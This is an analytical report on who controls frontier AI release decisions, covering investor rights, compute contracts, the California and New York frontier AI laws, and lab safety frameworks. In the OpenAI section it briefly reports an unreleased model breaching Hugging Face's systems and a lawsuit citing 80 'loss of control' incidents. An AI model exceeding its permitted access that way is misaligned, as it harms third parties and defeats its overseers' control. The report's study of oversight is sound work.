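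OpenAI's directors did not learn of the test from Altman, though he had briefed them for many hours. The New Yorker reports that an employee stopped one director, Tasha McCauley, as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists the deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal, but the CMA found that the dismissal had nothing to do with concerns about Microsoft. Both could be right if the directors were troubled by Altman's silence.

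The Indian test is the closest thing to a documented case of an investor bringing a launch forward. Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in, so it did not have to press OpenAI's executives for an early date. A joint committee can prevent such a launch only if a partner that ignores it faces consequences, and there is no public record of Microsoft having faced any.

Two other disputes concerned what the board had approved, or whether it needed to approve anything:

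- In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this from an excerpt of Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, which relies on insiders' accounts.
- Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave a deposition that the court saw at the Musk trial. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the board, and that this was untrue. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who had joined as its general counsel, as TechYes (2026) reports.

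Murati's evidence is the stronger of the two because she was under oath and describing her own conversation. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a probably related claim that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. But Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked an expert witness to assume this was true, so a disclosure should not cite it as a finding.

In both disputes, senior people at OpenAI had to find out for themselves what the joint board had approved or was supposed to review. A disclosure that such a board exists should therefore also give, for each major release, the date of the board's decision and the version of the model it covered.

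### The terms since October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models now runs until 2032 and includes models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say in the announcement who decides which guardrails are appropriate. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel must verify it. A further amendment, announced in April 2026, made the licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud.

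These changes weakened Microsoft's control over where OpenAI's models are available, but Microsoft kept the access that made the Indian test possible.

It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI names its internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee as the bodies that may review and oversee its safety determinations, and neither is shared with Microsoft. But neither company appears to have announced that the joint board has closed, and it could still be meeting even though the post doesn't mention it. Until one of the companies clarifies this, a disclosure should describe the board's status as unconfirmed, and a regulator should ask when the board last approved or refused a model.

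### Computing contracts as leverage

According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon has no vote, board seat or observer at Anthropic, and Anthropic's registration statement caps Amazon's stake at 12%. Any influence Amazon has comes from money and computing power. The amounts grew between the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus and the public filing.

| Supplier | Minimum in the September draft | Minimum in the public filing | End date |
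| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion | 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | 2033 (draft) |
| Total | $252.5 billion | $269.4 billion | |

The draft figures come from the Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), and the later ones from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends too little with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

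Much of the case for calling this leverage comes from Anthropic. It tells investors that the three companies are also its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also warns that its business would suffer if a supplier cut back, repriced or ended its supply of computing power. The same three clouds brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, so a supplier could hurt its sales as well as its research. Amazon also has leverage through its financing of up to $15 billion, which it is providing in $5 billion instalments that Anthropic must reach computing-capacity milestones to receive.

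The opposing argument is that no single supplier can do much to a customer that has several. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic is also leasing capacity directly, to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. In OpenAI's case, the CMA gave weight to the company's new freedom to buy computing power elsewhere, but still found a high degree of influence. Anthropic's suppliers are also not interchangeable. In a funding announcement published by the Singaporean investor GIC, Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner.

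Anthropic also faces risks from newer suppliers such as SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. Anthropic has agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. The September draft described such agreements as largely cancellable at 90 days' notice. This would help Anthropic if it needed less capacity, but if SpaceX can also cancel, it could withdraw the capacity on the same notice.

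Having several suppliers probably weakens each one's threat to cut Anthropic off, but it doesn't reduce the amount Anthropic owes. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $31 billion a year if spread evenly over the contract periods in the September draft. That is a little under half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic must make these payments even while a delayed model brings in no revenue, so they could affect a launch date without anyone at Amazon or Google contacting the company.

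Mowshowitz says Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover those minimum payments for roughly four years if it had no other costs. That allows the company some patience for now, but the pressure would grow if the cash ran down or sales slowed. A disclosure should therefore list the fixed commitments alongside the cash available to meet them.

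### Where each right surfaces

Listed developers attach their material contracts to their securities filings, but the SEC allows them to black out some terms. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank in one part of its public filing. A supplier's filings sometimes give the missing terms. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus lists a cloud agreement at $1.25 billion a month, while Google's and Amazon's filings include their much larger deals only within bigger totals.

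| Right | Where to look | What to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent or consultation | Material contracts; investor agreements; competition decisions | Which steps it covers, and whether the developer can go ahead after an objection |
| Board observer or unused right to appoint a director | Related-party notes; company announcements; competition decisions | When the right began and ended, and which board it applied to |
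| Exclusivity | Material contracts; risk factors; the partner's own filings | Which products it covers, and when it expires |
| Access to models | Licence agreements; competition decisions | Whether the partner can launch a model before the developer's safety review ends |
| Joint approval committee | Both companies' safety policies; court exhibits and testimony | Who sits on it, whether it can block a release, and when it last did |
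| Dependence on computing power | Notes on commitments and related parties; risk factors; suppliers' filings | The minimum payment, each supplier's share of capacity, and who can cancel at what notice |

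## Tracing a release decision through a published safety framework

An investor's contract may limit where a developer can release a model, but developers make most release decisions internally. The best public account of how they do so is usually their safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks. Readers should be able to learn from it who can release a model, who can stop a release, and who only gives advice.

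Verbs are a better guide than job titles to who makes the decision. Someone who "approves", "accepts" or "decides" has decision authority, while someone who "recommends" or "advises" may have none. "Oversees" could mean either, so the reader has to check whether that person can reverse the decision. Sentences that leave out the person need the most care. Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented developer, writes that "models are released once residual risk has been judged acceptable". The person judging the risk could be the product officer who wants to launch, even though the wording sounds strict.

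### California's governance clauses

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. A database of AI laws and policies reproduces the text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Two of them bear directly on who decides:

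- Section 22757.12(a)(4) covers "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model, or to use it extensively inside the company.
- Section 22757.12(a)(9) covers "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

Neither clause requires a developer to give the decision-maker's name, or even a job title. A developer could probably comply by describing a committee's review without explaining whether the committee can block a release. The Act also does not require the developer to disclose that a decision-maker works for an investor or owns shares.

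The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. The report does not have to name who authorised the release, though a developer could do so under "other steps".

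Under the Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This seems to include giving it to an investor that wants to put it in a product. The definition excludes giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it, but the main purpose can be disputed. Microsoft's 2022 trial of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, for example, was called a test, but members of the public used the model. It is also unclear from the Act whether a parent company counts as a third party.

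Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The incident form does not have to identify who approved the model's release.

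Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But if the law doesn't require a name, a developer can leave it out without marking the omission or giving a reason that someone could challenge. A framework with no redactions may therefore still lack the most important facts about control.

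### New York's version

The New York State Legislature used the same ten subjects in section 1421 of the RAISE Act, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. A regulator could still argue that a detailed description of a release decision has to include who makes it. The developer would answer that New York amended the Act to bring it closer to California's, so the small difference in wording shouldn't create a new duty.

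New York could settle the point without passing another law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power under the Act, which the responsible agency in California lacks. Morrison Foerster adds that the new office can impose further reporting or publication requirements. For now, the only people a developer has to name are certain owners and the three contacts in its ownership statement under section 1428. Those contacts answer the regulator's questions and need not have any say in a release.

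| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | Framework; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | The same, with the framework "in detail" |
| Sent to the state without a duty to publish | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; ownership statement |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same |
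| Decision-maker's name | Not required | Not required |
| Decision-maker's ties to investors | Not required | Not required, unless the person is also a listed owner |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a commitment to allocate responsibility for systemic risk across oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. "Ownership" here means responsibility for managing a risk, not holding shares. Readers can usefully ask who holds each of these responsibilities, because the person who manages a risk should not be the only one who checks how well it is managed.

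Section 6 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names OpenAI Ireland Limited and its board in answer to who controls these decisions. It also mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews, which could count as monitoring or assurance. It does not say who is responsible for particular risks, such as cyberattacks, and it does not name the directors or disclose any ties they have to investors.

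OpenAI calls this document the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework for the EU. The fuller version may contain the missing names, so a regulator should ask for it before concluding that OpenAI has not assigned the roles.

### How the decision moves through OpenAI

When OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May 2026, it called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. A reader needs both documents to trace a release decision. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. A model within those levels "may be approved", but the sentence does not identify who approves it. Section 6 then refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for the details.

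Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group first uses a Capabilities Report, which collects the test results, to judge whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes how someone could still cause severe harm and how well the safeguards work. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision.

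The advisory group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. These choices affect which risks get attention months before a launch. But the group cannot stop the launch, and the framework asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

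The chief executive also controls the resources for safeguards, which can be expensive. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Investors ultimately bear part of the expense, so their influence over the chief executive matters well before the release decision.

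Outside evaluators are among the people OpenAI consults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal models and systems. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI expects this work to produce public reports, which could make a bad decision harder to defend. ITPro does not report that the evaluators can block a release.

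### Finding the people behind OpenAI's job titles

The Preparedness Framework does not name the advisory group's members. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said the group had worked under an employee named Agarwal for two months, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, so anyone writing a disclosure should check who holds the position before naming Agarwal as the current chair.

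Sam Altman can designate someone else to decide, so his title alone doesn't establish who approved a particular model. The same article reports that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, became chair of the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and that Altman was no longer a member. Neither OpenAI framework states what shares these people hold or whether they have ties to an investor.

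| Role at OpenAI | Person named in the frameworks | Ties stated there | Power to block a release | Duty to report a decision or override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Advisory Group | No | No | None; it recommends | OpenAI records its decision and reasoning; employees can request a summary |
| Chief executive or designee | No | No | Yes | OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major deployments, but need not say that the executive rejected advice |
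| Safety and Security Committee, and the board | No | No | The board can reverse a decision | None stated |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland | No | No | Not stated | None stated |

A post named in the framework may also have changed since publication. OpenAI lists its Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose updates to the governance framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Anyone tracing a release decision should check who holds the post now and whom that person reports to.

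The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when it launches a model against the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI could easily add this duty, because it has already accepted a similar one. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk, but it must then acknowledge the change publicly.

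### Gaps between OpenAI's two frameworks

The two documents differ in the risks they cover. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework's threshold is far lower, at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, while OpenAI says it handles persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework.

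Under Appendix B, the advisory group assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement risks. The appendix doesn't specify who accepts the remaining risk of a model that might manipulate voters. The same executive probably does, and the governance framework mentions the advisory group's recommendations in general terms. But anyone writing a disclosure should confirm this with OpenAI before stating that the Appendix B process covers every risk.

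Control also includes the power to change the rules. The advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard decision process, so the chief executive can change the rules for his own decisions, subject to the board. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the governance framework and presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but the framework does not require either body to approve updates. OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

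### The framework OpenAI used for Astra

A disclosure should give the version of the framework that applied, as OpenAI's Astra model shows. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework called a capability "Critical" if it created a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of severe harm. OpenAI said it had no model with such a capability and expected to update the framework before it had one. For Critical cybersecurity capabilities, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

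The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. The company had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for deployment and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. Many research workloads related to Astra also remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

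On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical in cybersecurity. It linked to the announcement of the April 2025 framework and described the safeguards a Critical model required. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Someone checking the Astra decision needs to know when OpenAI settled on the Critical safeguards, whether development continued before then, and who judged the safeguards good enough.

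In its November post about its release process, OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas Appendix B makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. The difference may be loose wording, or OpenAI may have made that review optional. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but doesn't say in that passage of the post who conducts it.

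In the same post, OpenAI says that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. This is evidence that OpenAI can stop a release despite the commercial cost. But OpenAI attributes these decisions to "we", so readers can't tell whether the advisory group persuaded the chief executive, the board intervened, or the chief executive acted first.

### Reading Anthropic's roles against its share register

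Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a Responsible Scaling Officer. A disclosure should state whether that officer decides or recommends, who can dismiss the officer, and whether a launch can proceed over the officer's objection. If the policy requires both the officer and the chief executive to agree, either can block a release. If the officer only advises, the role is closer to that of OpenAI's advisory group, despite the title. The writer should take these answers from the policy and the California framework in force on the release date, and note any difference between the two documents.

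The officer's financial interest may be harder to find. Anthropic's securities filings must list the holdings of directors and top executives, but an officer below that rank could own a lot of stock without being listed. The writer should also check whether the officer is a co-founder. A co-founder in the post would have one of the seven votes inside Founder LLC, and so would help choose some of the directors who review the officer's work.

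The ties are clearer for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company's filings disclose his shareholding and describe his vote among the founders, which is more than either OpenAI framework discloses about Altman's interests. The trust can influence Amodei only through the directors it elects. The filings do not replace a safety policy that states who can approve or block a launch.

### False statements and broken promises

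California and New York both prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. Neither ban covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer that claimed its board approved every release, when the board had never seen some of them, would be at risk under these rules. Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose Larkspur announced that "an independent panel" had cleared its model but didn't mention that the cloud company paid the panel's members. The attorney general could call that misleading. Larkspur would reply that the law never required it to disclose the payments and that the panel's technical judgment was sound. The result would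 probably depend on whether the payments could have affected the panel's advice.

Large developers can also be penalized for failing to follow their own framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI designates its governance framework under California law, but much of the decision process is in the Preparedness Framework. A prosecutor could argue that section 6 incorporates Appendix B, and that OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond its legal duties. Even if OpenAI won that argument, a false claim that it followed Appendix B could still be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

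A launch against the advisory group's advice would not necessarily breach either document, because Appendix B lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk. Deploying a model that OpenAI itself had found to be above acceptable risk levels would be a clearer breach. A vague framework is therefore safer for a developer than a precise one, because it contains fewer specific commitments that the developer could break.

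Only the state attorneys general can bring these penalty cases. Before New York amended the Act, its maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. The company owes the penalties, so an executive who made the decision would not have to pay them. The publicity of a lawsuit and the documents it might reveal probably deter a large developer more than the fine does.

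Federal action could remove even this pressure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees both laws as possible targets of President Trump's executive order, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Developers could still publish their frameworks, but readers would rely more on the companies' own promises.

### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish this person for disclosing information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a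 catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

A safety tester would meet these conditions more easily than the person most likely to know about investor pressure. An employee in Larkspur's finance department might see an email in which the cloud company demands a June launch, but probably isn't covered by these protections. The Act preserves California's general whistleblower law, which may help other employees who report violations. But the email alone would not show a violation, because SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose investor pressure. It would be stronger evidence if Larkspur had skipped a promised test to meet the date.

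Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company and provide monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused of wrongdoing. A report about an investor's pressure could therefore reach a director whom the investor appointed, unless the employee had accused that director. Developers should disclose who receives these reports and what ties those people have to investors or a parent company.

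An employee covered by SB 53 who sues over retaliation must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Morrison Foerster points out that New York's Act has no equivalent protection. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation and promises an appropriate investigation. The framework covers more people than SB 53 but doesn't give them these advantages in court.

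### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. He also blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. That accusation concerns the incentives behind release decisions, but no court has ruled on it yet.

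The remarks ITPro quotes do not mention SB 53, so a disclosure should not describe the lawsuit as enforcing the Act's framework or false-statement rules unless the complaint relies on them. New York cannot enforce its amended Act until it takes effect in January. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual, anonymised information about covered employees' reports, which should give some idea of how often employees use the protections.

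## Reading the disclosures of labs owned by a larger company

An independent developer such as Anthropic has its own directors and shareholders, and a reader can start with them. A lab inside a larger company may have neither. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, Meta develops its models in-house, and xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Almost everyone with a say in a release at these labs works for the parent and is therefore an affiliated decision-maker, so the label isn't very informative. It is more useful to ask whether anyone who can stop a release answers to somebody other than the parent's chief executive.

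### How a lab disappears into its parent's accounts

A listed American company reports results by segment, meaning the divisions its top management uses to run the business. Alphabet has reported the cost of developing its general AI models as a central expense, outside segments such as Google Cloud. Meta has reported its apps and its virtual-reality business separately, with no segment for AI models. Readers cannot look up what the lab earns or loses in either case.

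SpaceX does have an AI segment, but it is broader than a model developer. It also includes advertising and subscriptions on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. The investor Tunguz took these figures for 2025 from SpaceX's registration statement:

| Segment | Revenue | Operating margin | Capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starlink (satellite internet) | $11.4 billion | +39% | $4.2 billion |
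| Space | $4.1 billion | −16% | $3.8 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −199% | $12.7 billion |

SpaceX's AI segment brought in 17% of the company's revenue and took about 61% of its capital spending. The segment's margin implies an operating loss of about $6.4 billion, but Semafor puts the AI arm's loss at $1.2 billion. The gap probably arises because Semafor uses adjusted figures, which leave out costs such as the depreciation of computers. The two numbers give very different impressions of how badly SpaceX needs revenue from its next Grok model. Neither shows how much a one-month delay to Grok would cost, because the segment also includes X's advertising.

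The SEC's staff also raised the question of whether SpaceX should give more detail about its AI business, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026), an analysis of the staff's letters to the company.

A group filing can also obscure who made a decision. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "we" means the parent and all its consolidated subsidiaries. If SpaceX writes that "we" offer a feature, the decision to offer it could have come from xAI's engineers, a product manager at X or Elon Musk. A disclosure of control has to name the legal entity and the job title of whoever decides.

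Some releases never appear in the filings, because securities law generally concerns material facts. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, American courts weigh both how likely it is and how large it would be.

Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented developer, has annual revenue of $500 million and postpones a model at a cost of $100 million. Its investors would want to know, since the delay would cost a fifth of its annual revenue. If a group with annual revenue of $400 billion bought Larkspur, the same delay would cost 0.025% of the group's revenue. The group's lawyers could reasonably leave the delay out of its disclosures, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

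A small sum can be material if it reveals something important, such as a breach of the law by management, so percentages alone do not determine materiality. But a parent company can still treat a safety decision as too minor to disclose far more easily than an independent lab can.

Litigation figures need similar care. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports that SpaceX recorded that sum for losses it considered probable and could reasonably estimate. That is about 4.5% of its $7.81 billion revenue for the quarter. The figure would exclude any case that SpaceX expected to win or whose cost it could not estimate. A writer should also check how much of the sum concerns Grok before citing it as the cost of a careless release.

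### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. In the February 2025 version, Google committed to making a model that had reached such a level generally available only after an appropriate corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The framework's examples of bodies that could approve the response to a dangerous capability were the lab's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

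So these councils could have real power to block a launch, but Google didn't specify which of them would decide in a given case. A disclosure should include this. If the lab's council decides, people close to the research can stop a model, whereas a Google-wide council may include people who are also responsible for Google's products. In either case, the members depend on Google for their pay and promotion, and under the framework nobody outside Alphabet had a veto.

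Google did not name the members there, so a reader cannot look up their shareholdings either.

The words "generally available" also matter, because a company can open a model to the public under a different label. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card, which describes the model and summarises its tests, about three weeks later. The card would have been little help to people who were already using the model, and it does not record who approved the launch.

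In September 2025, Google revised the framework to extend safety-case reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. Anyone tracing a later Gemini release needs the version in force on the release date, as well as the dates when outsiders first got access, when the model became generally available, and when Google published the safety results. If the first of these dates is much earlier than the others, the next question is who approved the early access.

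### Meta and the delay of Muse

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave the release decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require stronger safeguards. Meta didn't identify the team's members, so readers couldn't tell whether the people responsible for safety sat on it with those responsible for the product.

Whoever is on Meta's leadership team works for Mark Zuckerberg, who is chief executive and chairman and holds most of the shareholder votes. The directors could overrule him on a launch, but he could then vote them out. A member of the leadership team can therefore block a model only as long as Zuckerberg accepts the decision.

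In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry did not need to slow down. The delay is some evidence that Meta will postpone a release for safety. It is weaker evidence of who can make Meta do so, since a founder with a majority of the votes can delay a product whenever he likes.

A fuller account would identify who first asked for the delay, what test result or incident prompted it, what Meta changed, and who then cleared the launch. It would also distinguish "safety" problems, such as a model that helps users attack computer networks, from "security" problems, such as model files that someone could steal, because different people at Meta may have the authority to act on each. Finally, it would give the dates of the concern and the decision. Companies also hold back models that perform badly, and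 a reader can rule out that explanation only by comparing the two dates.

### Musk's authority over xAI

SpaceX tells investors a lot about who controls the company. Musk is its founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Class B shares have ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the directors. Musk chooses those directors as long as he has most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he has most of the combined vote. SpaceX says he will be able to control the outcome of matters that need shareholder approval.

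These positions and votes give Musk the final say over a Grok release in practice, but he may not personally approve each model. If he leaves most launches to someone else, a disclosure should name that person.

xAI's own policy is less definite. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers such as cyberattacks. An owner could be someone who stops a launch or someone who merely keeps track of the problem.

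Any names in a disclosure would also need dates, because the people in charge can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that half of xAI's founding team had left by 11 February 2026, nine days after the merger took effect. It also mentions reports of internal tension over the pace of product development. An outsider can't tell whether safety testing was part of that tension, but someone who left over the pace of work would be worth asking.

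xAI's record on publication is mixed. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report on a model's risks and tests that other leading labs had made standard. Nolan (2025) reports that xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details. It published a model card the following month. A launch like that would probably now breach California's transparency-report requirement.

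The table shows what each company stated about who controls its releases. The entries for the three labs come from their 2025 frameworks, and the last row comes from SpaceX's filing.

| Company | Role named | Person named | Ties stated | Power to block | Duty to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies, such as the lab's AGI Safety Council | No | No | Yes, for models at a critical capability level | California's transparency report, which need not name the approver |
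| Meta | A leadership team | No | No | Yes | The same |
| xAI | Risk owners | No | No | Unclear | The same |
| SpaceX | Chief executive and chairman | Elon Musk | Yes, his shares and votes | Yes, through control of the company | His holdings, but not his part in a release |

The only row that names a person comes from a document written for investors, in which securities law required SpaceX to explain who controls its shares. The labs were free to identify who makes their safety decisions by committee and job title instead of by name.

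### What SpaceX tells investors about AI risk

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the amended registration statement of 3 June 2026, has several pages on the risks of its AI products. SpaceX says Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode give users more flexibility and control, but warns that they carry heightened risks, including explicit content, misinformation, and potentially non-consensual or exploitative images.

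This is useful evidence about a release decision because it shows that SpaceX had identified the danger and was still offering the modes when it filed. But SpaceX does not say in that passage who weighed the danger against the appeal to users, or whether anyone at xAI advised against the modes.

The company also reports investigations in the United States and abroad into allegations that people used its AI products to make non-consensual explicit images and to depict children in sexualised contexts. It faces lawsuits over the same allegations. The Irish Data Protection Commission opened a large inquiry in February 2026 into whether the AI segment complied with EU law in handling Europeans' personal data, including children's. The Federal Trade Commission has asked SpaceX and other companies how they evaluate chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

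SpaceX warns that it could lose access to certain markets because of inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery, and says this has happened before. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (April 2026) notes that it was unclear whether a regulator could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, though xAI had said in January that it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images.

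The answer would affect the incentives inside the group. Starlink's managers would have a strong reason to object to a reckless launch if a scandal over Grok could keep Starlink out of a country, but they could leave the matter to xAI if only xAI would suffer.

SpaceX also mentions the California and New York frontier AI laws, and warns that such laws and regulations could raise costs, delay or halt deployment, or force it to change or withdraw features such as the less constrained modes. It presents safety rules as a threat to revenue, as one would expect, because a company writes its risk factors to warn shareholders about losses to the business. Readers interested in danger to the public have to infer it from the lawsuits and fines.

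The filing identifies some outsiders who can restrict Grok. Apple and Google can suspend or remove the company's mobile apps from their stores for breaking store rules, including content rules, though users could still reach Grok on the web. Google is also one of xAI's main competitors, so it may have a conflict of interest. Regulators can impose fines or block access to a market, but they and the app stores usually act after a release.

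SpaceX's rocket business faces a much stronger outside check than its AI business. It needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch. After several Starship test flights went wrong, the rocket could fly again only once the FAA had determined that the failure did not affect public safety and had approved the corrective actions. No American regulator licenses new versions of Grok in this way, so the company's own managers can release them when they choose.

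### The letters to SpaceX and the SEC

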